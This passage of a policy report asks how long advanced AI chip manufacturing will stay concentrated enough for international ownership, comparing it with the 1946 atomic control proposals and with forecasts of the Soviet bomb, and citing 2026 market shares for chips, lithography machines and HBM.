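# How long advanced chip fabrication will stay concentrated enough for international ownership

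## The ownership proposal of 1946 and how advanced chips are made

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Only a few firms can manufacture them, and those firms all buy their most important machines from one Dutch company. If an international authority owned the plants that make these chips, for how many years could it control who gets them? It could refuse a buyer only for as long as the buyer had no other supplier.

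In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body own and run the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The Soviet Union did not agree, and tested its own bomb in 1949. In this report, international ownership likewise means that an international authority would own and run chip plants, rather than inspect plants that states or firms own.

### The proposal of 1946

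Five consultants to the State Department developed the ownership proposal in seven weeks and published it in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. Three of the five were business executives. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war, did the most to shape the text, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

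The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, first tried to make inspection work, then gave up on it. A power programme and a bomb programme use the same mines, reactors and separation plants through most of their stages, so an inspector at a national plant has to establish what the owner means to do with the product, which is much harder than finding the plant. For a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium as a gas, they cited an estimate of 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They doubted that able scientists would want such a job. They also expected inspectors who did no research to fall behind the people they were inspecting, until they could no longer recognise a new type of factory. National rivalry made this worse, because a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

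Ownership changes what counts as a violation. If only the authority may lawfully mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, anyone else's mine or reactor is illegal from the day it opens, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". They still wanted some inspection, mainly to find hidden mines, but the inspectors' task would be far simpler.

The Atomic Development Authority proposed by Barnard and colleagues would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would have run the mines and refineries, owned and operated all plants making plutonium or enriched uranium in dangerous quantities, and held a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Governments and companies would have kept the rest under licence: small research reactors, radioactive tracers, and power reactors burning fuel that the authority had altered to make it hard to use in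 a bomb. The authority would also have spread its plants among countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its soil would gain no lasting advantage over others with similar plants on theirs. Barnard and colleagues relied on this safeguard because they did not expect a United Nations guard to be able to hold a plant against the country around it.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented an amended version on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) added fixed punishments for violators and demanded that no great power be able to veto them. He was looser on ownership, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, but he wanted the authority to have complete managerial control of the production plants and to own their output. That last provision would matter most for chips, because whoever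 owns the output decides who receives it.

Within a week, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing stocks (Smith, 1946). The commission later backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with two abstentions, but the plan never came into force.

Barnard and colleagues reported general agreement that the American lead would not last and that the situation would have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. That was a wide range for a plan whose timing depended on how long the lead lasted. They divided the lead into knowledge, which negotiations would gradually reveal, and physical plants, which nobody could move or copy quickly. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee estimated that a country otherwise able to arm itself within five years might save up to a year by learning what the negotiations required the Americans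 to disclose. Baruch told the commission that another country might need "several years" to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants.

So the American monopoly had to last only until the other powers joined the plan. Once they had, the authority would have held the monopoly instead. A scheme for chips would face a similar deadline, because countries would have to join during the period of concentration, meaning the years in which a small set of firms makes nearly all advanced AI chips.

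The drafters of 1946 had an easier problem in one respect, because bombs need uranium and rich uranium ore occurs in relatively few places. Barnard and colleagues remarked that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or some other common material. Chips are made from silicon, which manufacturers extract from quartz and sand, so no authority could control chip production by controlling the mines. The machinery and the skill to use it are scarce, and how long they might stay scarce depends on how the manufacturing works.

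### From design to finished chip

Designing a chip and making it are usually separate businesses. Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, owns no chip plants. Its most advanced processors are made by Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Samsung, of South Korea, and Intel, of the United States, both design and make chips. China's Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make them. CXMT is China's largest maker of memory chips. The foundries all buy lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, from ASML of the Netherlands, the only commercial maker of the most advanced type.

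Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide written for ASML, describes what happens to it in the plant, or fab:

1. Deposition: a machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material.
2. Resist: another machine coats the film with a chemical that changes when light strikes it.
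3. Lithography: light passes the pattern for one layer of the circuit onto the resist, shrinking it on the way.
4. Etching: after the altered resist washes away, gases or chemical baths cut the pattern into the material underneath.
5. Ion implantation: a beam of charged atoms changes how well chosen areas of the silicon conduct, which is how the transistors form.

The cycle then repeats for the next layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each must line up with those below it to within nanometres. Going from design to mass production can take up to four months, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces of silicon called dies.

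The yield is the share of dies that work. It falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly and at random, the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of 1 cm² phone chips would work, compared with 45% of 4 cm² AI dies and 26% of 6.65 cm² dies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, says this is the likely reason Huawei went from two dies of about 6.65 cm² in its 2025 flagship chip to two of about 4 cm² in its successor.

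The logic die, which does the calculating, needs fast memory to be useful for AI. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. During packaging, they mount the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon carrying thousands of fine wires. These short connections deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Designers also use packaging to join several logic dies, because a single one cannot be much larger than about 850 mm².

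A country that wants to supply itself therefore needs large quantities of logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging, and the scarcest of these limits its output. An authority that owned the world's best logic plants would control only one of several bottlenecks.

### Why 7 nm is hard to pass without EUV

Foundries label each generation of their process with a length, such as 7 nm or 2 nm. The label, or node, no longer measures anything on the chip; a smaller number means smaller and denser transistors. What a lithography machine can print does have a measurable limit, which ASML gives as:

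CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature one exposure can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect and focus. The factor k1 accounts for everything else in the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the best of them. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. ASML got past that in 2003 by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives the resulting aperture as 1.35. With these numbers, the formula gives a limit of about 36 nm. In practice the limit is 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*.

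Chipmakers get below that by multipatterning, or building up one layer in several rounds. They can print half of the lines, etch them, and then print the other half in the gaps. Or they can print one set of lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice gives four walls for every printed line. Lines 38 nm wide with gaps of 38 nm repeat every 76 nm. One doubling reduces that spacing to 38 nm, and a second reduces it to 19 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that the tightest wiring on SMIC's newest process repeats every 32.5 nm. A single doubling would not bring the spacing that low, which is consistent with Tom's Hardware's description of the process as quadruple patterning.

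Immersion DUV is optically capable of 7 nm, but the obstacle is the extra rounds of patterning it needs. ASML counted 34 lithography steps at that node with immersion and multipatterning, against 9 with its newer machines, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, published in 2016 before those machines were ready for production. ASML had some interest in that comparison because it had the new machines to sell, but chipmakers quoted in the article also wanted the change. Every added step is another chance to misalign the pattern or introduce a defect. In the wiring layers, Tom's Hardware warns, yield can collapse abruptly once the errors exceed what the design tolerates.

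AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018 with immersion machines and used EUV machines for 5 nm in 2020. This is consistent with a limit of about 7 nm for immersion machines. That limit is best read as the point where multipatterning gets expensive and unreliable, and a government willing to pay for poor yields can make somewhat more advanced chips.

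The newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even with a numerical aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a limit of about 10 nm, so a single exposure can replace several. The light is difficult to make. Inside the machine, a generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each travelling at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Most materials absorb this light, including lenses and air, so ASML had to use mirrors in a vacuum and polish them to within an atom's thickness. Each machine has more than 100,000 components. Under US pressure, the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so immersion DUV machines are the best that Chinese fabs can buy.

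### A first machine, commercial scale, and enough chips

The question of when China will be able to make advanced chips could refer to any of three dates, and people often estimate one using evidence about another. For instance, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus depends on when China has a "fully functional" EUV machine. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, points out that a single prototype might satisfy that wording many years before any machine was producing chips in volume.

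The earliest date is when a machine or chip first works. ASML shipped demonstration EUV tools from 2006 and a full prototype in 2010. It shipped its first EUV tool built for high-volume production in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC put it to commercial use in 2019. ASML, which was the first company to get there and had investment from three of the world's best chipmakers, therefore took about thirteen years to go from a working machine to commercial use.

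Commercial scale means that machines are running in fabs and producing saleable wafers of the relevant product in volume. SMIC can make a production-quality phone processor on its newest process, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for data-centre AI chips on the same lines because those chips are so much larger. A country can also make advanced chips before it can build the machines needed to produce them. SMIC reached 7 nm with imported lithography machines, so Chinese 7 nm chips don't prove that China can make those machines.

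The date that matters for ownership is the last one, when a rival produces enough chips that a buyer refused by the authority can get what it needs elsewhere. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so a rival's first chip, or even its first thousand, changes very little. Baruch made a similar point in 1946 when he remarked that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb, although even a small stock of bombs is a serious threat, unlike a small stock of AI chips. The closest counterpart in chipmaking to the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, is a first working EUV machine, and it would take further years to get from that machine to a supply large enough to matter.

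## Historical evidence: forecasts of the American atomic monopoly and its end in 1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months, from 16 July 1945, when the United States tested its first bomb in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. Many well-informed people forecast how long the monopoly would last, and most overestimated it, some by more than a decade.

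### What people predicted

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists who directed American wartime research, made one of the earliest and best forecasts. In a September 1944 memorandum, before a bomb existed, they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could have one in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project. President Roosevelt apparently believed that the United States and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves. Two historians see the memorandum as an attempt to talk senior officials out of that idea (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). In April 1945, Stimson told President Truman that no other nation could catch up for "some years", without saying how many, but that the United States would almost certainly not keep its position indefinitely (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the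 President*).

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired and which advised on the bomb's use and on postwar policy, put the question to four executives whose companies had worked on the American plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, draws on the minutes:

- Walter Carpenter of DuPont said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, which made plutonium, even if they already had the basic plans.
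- George Bucher of Westinghouse thought they could have an electromagnetic plant for enriching uranium in full operation in three years at the earliest, if they used captured German scientists.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide said ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, the other main way to enrich uranium. He expected the barrier, the delicate screen that separates the isotopes, to take five years by itself.
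- James White of Tennessee Eastman gave no date in Houghton's account, but doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough for a plant like his. Bucher also saw precision tools as a major obstacle.

The committee came to believe that the United States had a lead of three to ten years, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*. But the executives were talking about different kinds of plants, and a country needs only one kind to make a bomb. The Soviet Union used plutonium in its first bomb, so the relevant answer was Carpenter's, which was about plutonium and was close to the actual time. White and Rafferty had doubts about enrichment, which that bomb did not require.

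General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was also at that meeting, and his estimates of how long the Soviets would need were far longer than Carpenter's. Gordin found in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves gave three different ranges in three months of 1945. In September he allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial problems with a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty, "more likely the latter". Houghton recounts that as late as June 1948 Groves told magazine readers the Soviets would have needed more than a decade even with a complete set of American blueprints, and adds that Truman thought they would never succeed in building a bomb.

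Scientists disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Leo Szilard suggested six years in October 1945, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five in 1946. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric who had recently visited the Soviet Union, said it might take three, according to Time. Many of these physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought highly of them. RAND researchers later supported this view, concluding from 1939 and 1940 papers that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any country's, Time reported. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the laboratory where the first reactor ran, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later called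 a bad guess.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid-to-late 1950s, while the Air Force predicted the date correctly, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises Gordin's book. Gordin remarks that the Air Force had reason to favour a short timeline because it would deliver American bombs, while the Navy had reason to favour a long one because it feared becoming obsolete.

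### The intelligence estimates

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's estimates office, which was supposed to combine what all the agencies knew. In October 1946 its analysts expected the Soviets to reach the production stage between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953 and were almost certain that it was impossible before 1951. In July 1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (CIA, 1948) gave Truman mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. British intelligence, working from similar assumptions about uranium, estimated January 1951.

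The American analysts repeated their two dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. On 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, they were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to Burr (2009). Steury observes that their estimates had become more precise but less accurate over three years of work.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Date expected for a Soviet bomb |
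|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Langmuir | 1946 | 1949 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA analysts | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| British intelligence | July 1948 | January 1951 |

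### Why the forecasts were too long

The analysts put most weight on uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the world's ore, and the following year it obtained exclusive rights from Belgium, according to the Nuclear Museum. Belgium ruled the Congo, which had the richest mines. Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of all producing countries. The West had ore that was more than half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore that was 1 or 2% uranium.

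Groves's letter also contained the reason this would fail. He wrote that the Soviets probably could not exploit their own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He estimated that, over ten years or more, the Trust group held only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop if it ignored cost, with Russia and Argentina holding the rest. The figure of 97% described what mines were producing in 1945, when hardly anyone had looked for uranium because its main use was as a yellow pigment. It was a poor guide to how much a desperate government could mine.

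By 1946 the Soviets were mining uranium in the Urals. They also took it from territory they occupied or dominated. In July 1949 the Department of State estimated Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, with roughly four-fifths coming from abroad, mainly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Gordin thinks the shortage of ore, which the Trust's purchases worsened, held the Soviet project back significantly, so denying a rival a key input did delay it, though by less than the analysts expected.

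Intelligence officers already had evidence that the Soviets had found enough uranium. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun to make extremely pure calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was to turn uranium ore into metal. Steury reports calculations that the shipments could support production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

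In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but that the Soviets could not have enough ore to run them. They trusted prewar geological surveys over the engineer's current report from inside the factory. Shipping papers and a chemical analysis of the calcium supported the engineer later that year, but had little effect. A year later the CIA conceded that it had underestimated Soviet ore reserves. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might build, but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

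When they lacked evidence, the analysts assumed the Soviets would follow the American timetable, which proved a very good guide. In June 1947 they supposed that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after starting theirs, so the analysts gave January 1950, 31 months from June 1947, as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. In fact the Soviets had started their first reactor in December 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts erred by counting from too late a date and by then setting their most probable date several years after the earliest possible one.

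They also made no allowance for spying. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on details of the American work, which saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr. Without that help, the test would have fallen in 1950 or 1951, within the range the analysts gave in 1946. Gordin notes that Groves, who knew more than anyone about Soviet penetration of the project, seems not to have considered it in his forecasts. In July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA's analysts still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from the spying. The Soviets also had help from German scientists, from the official account of the project that the American government published in 1945, and from knowing that a bomb would work.

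Groves had told Congress that whether the Soviets needed five years or twenty depended entirely on how "all-out" their effort was, but his longer forecasts make sense only for a fairly ordinary effort. Stalin could strip factories from eastern and central Europe, search Central Asia for uranium and let civilians go without, and he did not have to worry about losing an election. The CIA's July 1948 memorandum hinted at his involvement, mentioning that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by slow progress the previous summer. This was a sign that the programme had the attention of the person best placed to speed it up, though it may also have looked like a sign of trouble. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* credited the result to the project's "top priority".

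Gordin adds that most forecasters never defined what they were forecasting. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that the Soviets could work out the "atom science" in perhaps two years, which is different from testing a bomb. A few months later he said the "secret" would last no more than five years. Others meant a working reactor or a stockpile. "Five years" was a popular answer in both 1945 and 1948, so the predicted date moved from 1950 to 1953.

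In Gordin's account, people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly. Groves gave a longer estimate because he knew how hard the industrial work had been and how much of the world's ore he controlled. The physicists were closer to the truth, but partly by luck. The industrial problems Groves worried about did slow the Soviets most, and the physicists had not foreseen how brutally Stalin would deal with those problems.

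### How bad were the official estimates?

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress after the test that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". His claim was defensible, since the test came about ten months before the earliest date in the 1948 estimate and four months before the start of the range given in 1946. The 1946 analysts had also called their work "at best educated guesswork", and Steury found that later analysts set out their assumptions just as carefully. *The only completely safe course* (Fay, 2014) argues that historians have misjudged these documents by treating them as predictions. An estimate describes a range of possible outcomes, and 1950 to 1953 was enough for the government to plan on.

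This defence works only for a reader who planned on the earliest date, which the CIA had told Truman was a remote possibility. The test came almost four years before the date the CIA called most probable. A senator who heard Hillenkoetter's explanation called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate", and he seems right about the central estimate, even if the range was respectable.

Fay also criticizes the people who received the estimates, who knew that the intelligence was flawed, fell back on their own ideas about how long the monopoly would last, and kept a military strategy that suited a monopoly because it was cheap. So a better forecast might not have changed much. For anyone negotiating against a deadline, the lesson is to plan around the early end of the forecast range. A plan that relies on the most probable date will be too late about half the time even if the forecasters are unbiased,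 and the forecasters in this case were biased.

### How many months the negotiators had

The diplomats could not use all 49 months, because they had to start by agreeing on what to propose.

| Date | Event | Months until the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | First American test | 49 |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for a United Nations commission | 45 |
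| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the commission | 43 |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan | 38 |
| 30 December 1946 | The commission votes for the plan, with the Soviet Union abstaining | 32 |
| 17 May 1948 | The commission reports a deadlock | 15 |

The American monopoly was 11 months old before there was a plan to discuss. The commission then worked on the plan for 23 months before declaring that it could not go on, and the monopoly lasted another 15 months with no serious prospect of agreement. Negotiators therefore had both a proposal and some hope of success for at most 23 of the monopoly's 49 months, slightly less than half. If the count stops when the Soviet Union declined to support the plan in December 1946, they had six and a half months.

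Few people at the time acted as though a few months mattered. At a cabinet meeting in September 1945, Stimson argued that there was no secret to give away because "the secret will give itself away". The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) show most of those present agreeing with him. But one official, Julius Krug, wanted to delay any decision for six months as a cooling-off period, and two others supported him. Six months turned out to be about an eighth of the monopoly, though it would have seemed a small delay to anyone who believed Groves's forecast.

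An agreement would also have needed time to take effect. The American delegation wanted to set up the international authority in stages, each leaving the participants reasonably secure, according to a 1946 Department of State record. If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan in December 1946, the authority would have had 32 months to survey the world's uranium, take over mines and plants, and confirm that nobody was cheating before the Soviets could have tested a bomb by continuing in secret.

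The talks on the plan broke down well over a year before the Soviet test, over disagreements that more time might not have settled, so the early end of the monopoly does not explain the plan's failure. But the expected length of the monopoly probably mattered to the Soviet side. In October 1947 Andrey Zhdanov, Stalin's deputy, called it "temporary", and two weeks later the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret. Molotov was bluffing, but Soviet leaders had much better information than Washington about how soon his claim would be true. A government that expects to have its own bomb in two years has little reason to accept foreign ownership of its mines. The monopoly gave the United States bargaining power only for as long as Moscow expected it to last, and Moscow presumably expected it to end sooner than Washington did.

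### The American lead after 1949

The United States had about 170 bombs when the Soviet Union broke the monopoly with one. The US government later declassified the American totals below, while the Soviet totals are estimates by the nuclear historians Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
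| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

The early Soviet numbers may make the programme look stronger than it was. Burr writes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, four years after the first test. American production had also started slowly. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, reports that the United States had barely fifty weapons in June 1948, nearly three years after Hiroshima, although war planners had assumed at least a hundred.

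The CIA forecast the number of Soviet bombs less accurately than the date of the first one. In July 1948 it thought the Soviets could have at most 50 bombs in 1955, even if they completed the first in mid-1950. A later estimate of the 1955 stockpile is about four times as high. Part of the gap comes from the Soviets starting earlier than the CIA had assumed. But the CIA's analysts had also based their figure on how much uranium they thought the Soviets could get. Because they underestimated the supply of ore, they underestimated both how soon production would start and how fast it would grow.

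The United States still had about twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1955. But its lead lost much of its political value as soon as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, because even a few bombs that might reach their targets changed what both governments thought they could risk. According to Burr, the Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 government paper that called for a huge increase in military spending, and made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

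### What applies to chips

The attempt to corner uranium is the part of this history most relevant to an authority that would own chip plants. The buyers seemed to control an overwhelming share of the market, but that share was measured at ordinary prices, and the Soviet government was willing to pay more. It extracted uranium from 1% ore, much as SMIC makes 7 nm chips on immersion machines. Export controls on lithography machines can therefore cause real delay without closing off the other routes. A follower will probably also benefit from knowing that the technology works, from hiring people who have worked on it, and from theft, which ASML has experienced.

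The forecasting errors are a warning, but they come from a single case. Many of the forecasters in the table relied on the same belief about uranium, so their forecasts were not independent, and applying their average error to EUV machines would be a mistake. It is more useful to check whether a long forecast depends on one supposedly fixed obstacle, as the CIA's did, and to take evidence against that obstacle seriously.

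Some of the forecasting errors of the 1940s are less likely now. The CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union and could not buy a Soviet bomb to take apart, but anyone can buy a Huawei phone. Prototype machines inside a Chinese laboratory, however, are nearly as hard to see as a Soviet reactor was. Doubts about precision manufacturing are also better founded for chips than they were for the bomb. Uranium proved plentiful once people searched for it, whereas an EUV machine has to be built and then run reliably for years, across dozens of layers on every wafer. The Soviets needed only enough plutonium for a few bombs, and their plants could be as wasteful as Stalin would tolerate. A copy of the 1945 bomb was also still a formidable weapon in 1949, while a Chinese copy of today's best chip will have to compete with whatever TSMC is making when the copy is ready.

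The largest difference between the atomic monopoly and the concentration of chip fabrication is in how much quantity matters. The United States had about 170 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union when its monopoly ended. If China made one advanced AI chip for every 170 made elsewhere, fabrication would be almost as concentrated as before.

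## Production figures: who makes AI chips in 2026 and how much China adds

In 2026 Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much AI computing power as Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

Nvidia's lead is only about four to one when counted in chips (5.9 million against 1.5 million). People who disagree about how fast China is catching up are often counting different things, such as wafers, dies, chips or revenue. Computing power is the best measure for an ownership scheme, because a buyer who was refused chips would have to find that computing power elsewhere.

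### Market shares at each stage

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | None |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, roughly 90% or more | Nikon |
| Foundry revenue, all processes | TSMC, 72.5% | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4%, several smaller firms |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, about 99% | CXMT and XMC, about 1% |
| Computing power of Nvidia's and Huawei's AI chips | TSMC, at least 96% | SMIC, under 4% |

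ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Its only competitor in immersion DUV, Nikon of Japan, sold 11 machines in the year to March 2024 and none in the next nine months. Van Gerven (2025), in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*, put ASML's share of immersion DUV at roughly 90%, but it must have been close to 100% in those nine months. Nikon wants to deliver a prototype of a new immersion machine to a major chipmaker by 2027.

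ASML dominates the market for immersion machines, but China has still been able to buy them. Chinese customers bought 41% of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025, mostly for older processes, Tom's Hardware reports. China's imports of all chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Silverado (2026), an American policy organisation. An authority that took over ASML could stop further sales to China but could not take back the machines already there.

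The HBM shares in the table are calculated from figures in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and estimates that this is 73 times the usable HBM Huawei gets from Chinese makers. Huawei buys about three-quarters of those makers' output, so Chinese makers supply a little under 1% of the world total. The same calculation for 2028 gives about 6%. HBM is therefore the stage where China's share is likely to grow fastest over the next two years, though from a very small base.

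TSMC's 96% in the last row is a minimum, because TSMC also made many of the logic dies in Huawei's older chips. Huawei bought those dies through a shell company, in breach of export controls.

### Why SMIC's revenue is a poor guide

The research firm TrendForce ranks the world's foundries by revenue each quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had a record 72.5% share, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). SMIC was half a percentage point behind Samsung, a narrow gap that Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) calls notable given the American restrictions. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in three months, compared with 1.8% for Samsung's foundry business.

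The ranking adds up revenue from every process, including ones that are decades old, and most of SMIC's business is in those older ones. SMIC could therefore move ahead in the ranking of a company that has EUV machines without matching it in advanced chips. TrendForce attributed SMIC's growth to PC makers buying chips early, to networking and peripheral chips for AI servers, and to flash memory.

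Sales by end use give the same impression. Consumer electronics brought in 44% of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter, with smartphones at 17% and computers and tablets at 16%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). In the third quarter SMIC's revenue rose again, to $3.19 billion. Its co-chief executive credited stronger demand than expected for "AI-related chips". His examples were BCD chips (which manage power), specialty memory and controllers, rather than AI processors, according to Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). An AI server needs many such chips, and SMIC can make them on old equipment.

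SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month in the third quarter, and 97.3% of that capacity was in use, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so SMIC's capacity across all processes is equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. The most widely used forecast of its advanced capacity, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is 60,000 wafers a month for 2026. If that is right, about an eighth of SMIC's capacity can make chips at 7 nm or better.

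TSMC's revenue grew by $4.3 billion in the second quarter, more than SMIC's total revenue in that quarter. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines had no spare capacity.

### New plants in allied countries

Several companies are trying to take leading-edge business from TSMC. Samsung's foundry won significant new orders in 2026 but is still far behind TSMC (Farooqui, 2026, *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*). Samsung has a new plant in Taylor, Texas, and Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona. Both companies have begun early production with ASML's newest EUV machines. Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government, aims to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027.

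If these companies succeed, an authority would have to acquire plants from four or five owners and persuade the governments of Japan and South Korea as well as Taiwan and the United States. That would make the scheme slower and more expensive to set up. Leaving the new plants out would be a bigger problem, because the authority's customers could go to Samsung or Intel instead. But the new plants are all in the United States or allied countries and depend on ASML, so they would not give China an independent supplier.

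Counting firms can therefore mislead, because the number of leading-edge manufacturers could double without another state becoming able to supply itself. The ownership scheme depends more on how many states, or blocs of allied states, can make AI chips in quantity without the others' permission. There is now one such bloc, and China is the only serious candidate to become a second.

### How Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output

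Epoch AI bases its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it thinks Huawei can get more logic dies than it has HBM to pair with them. For each source of HBM, it calculates how many chips that source could equip.

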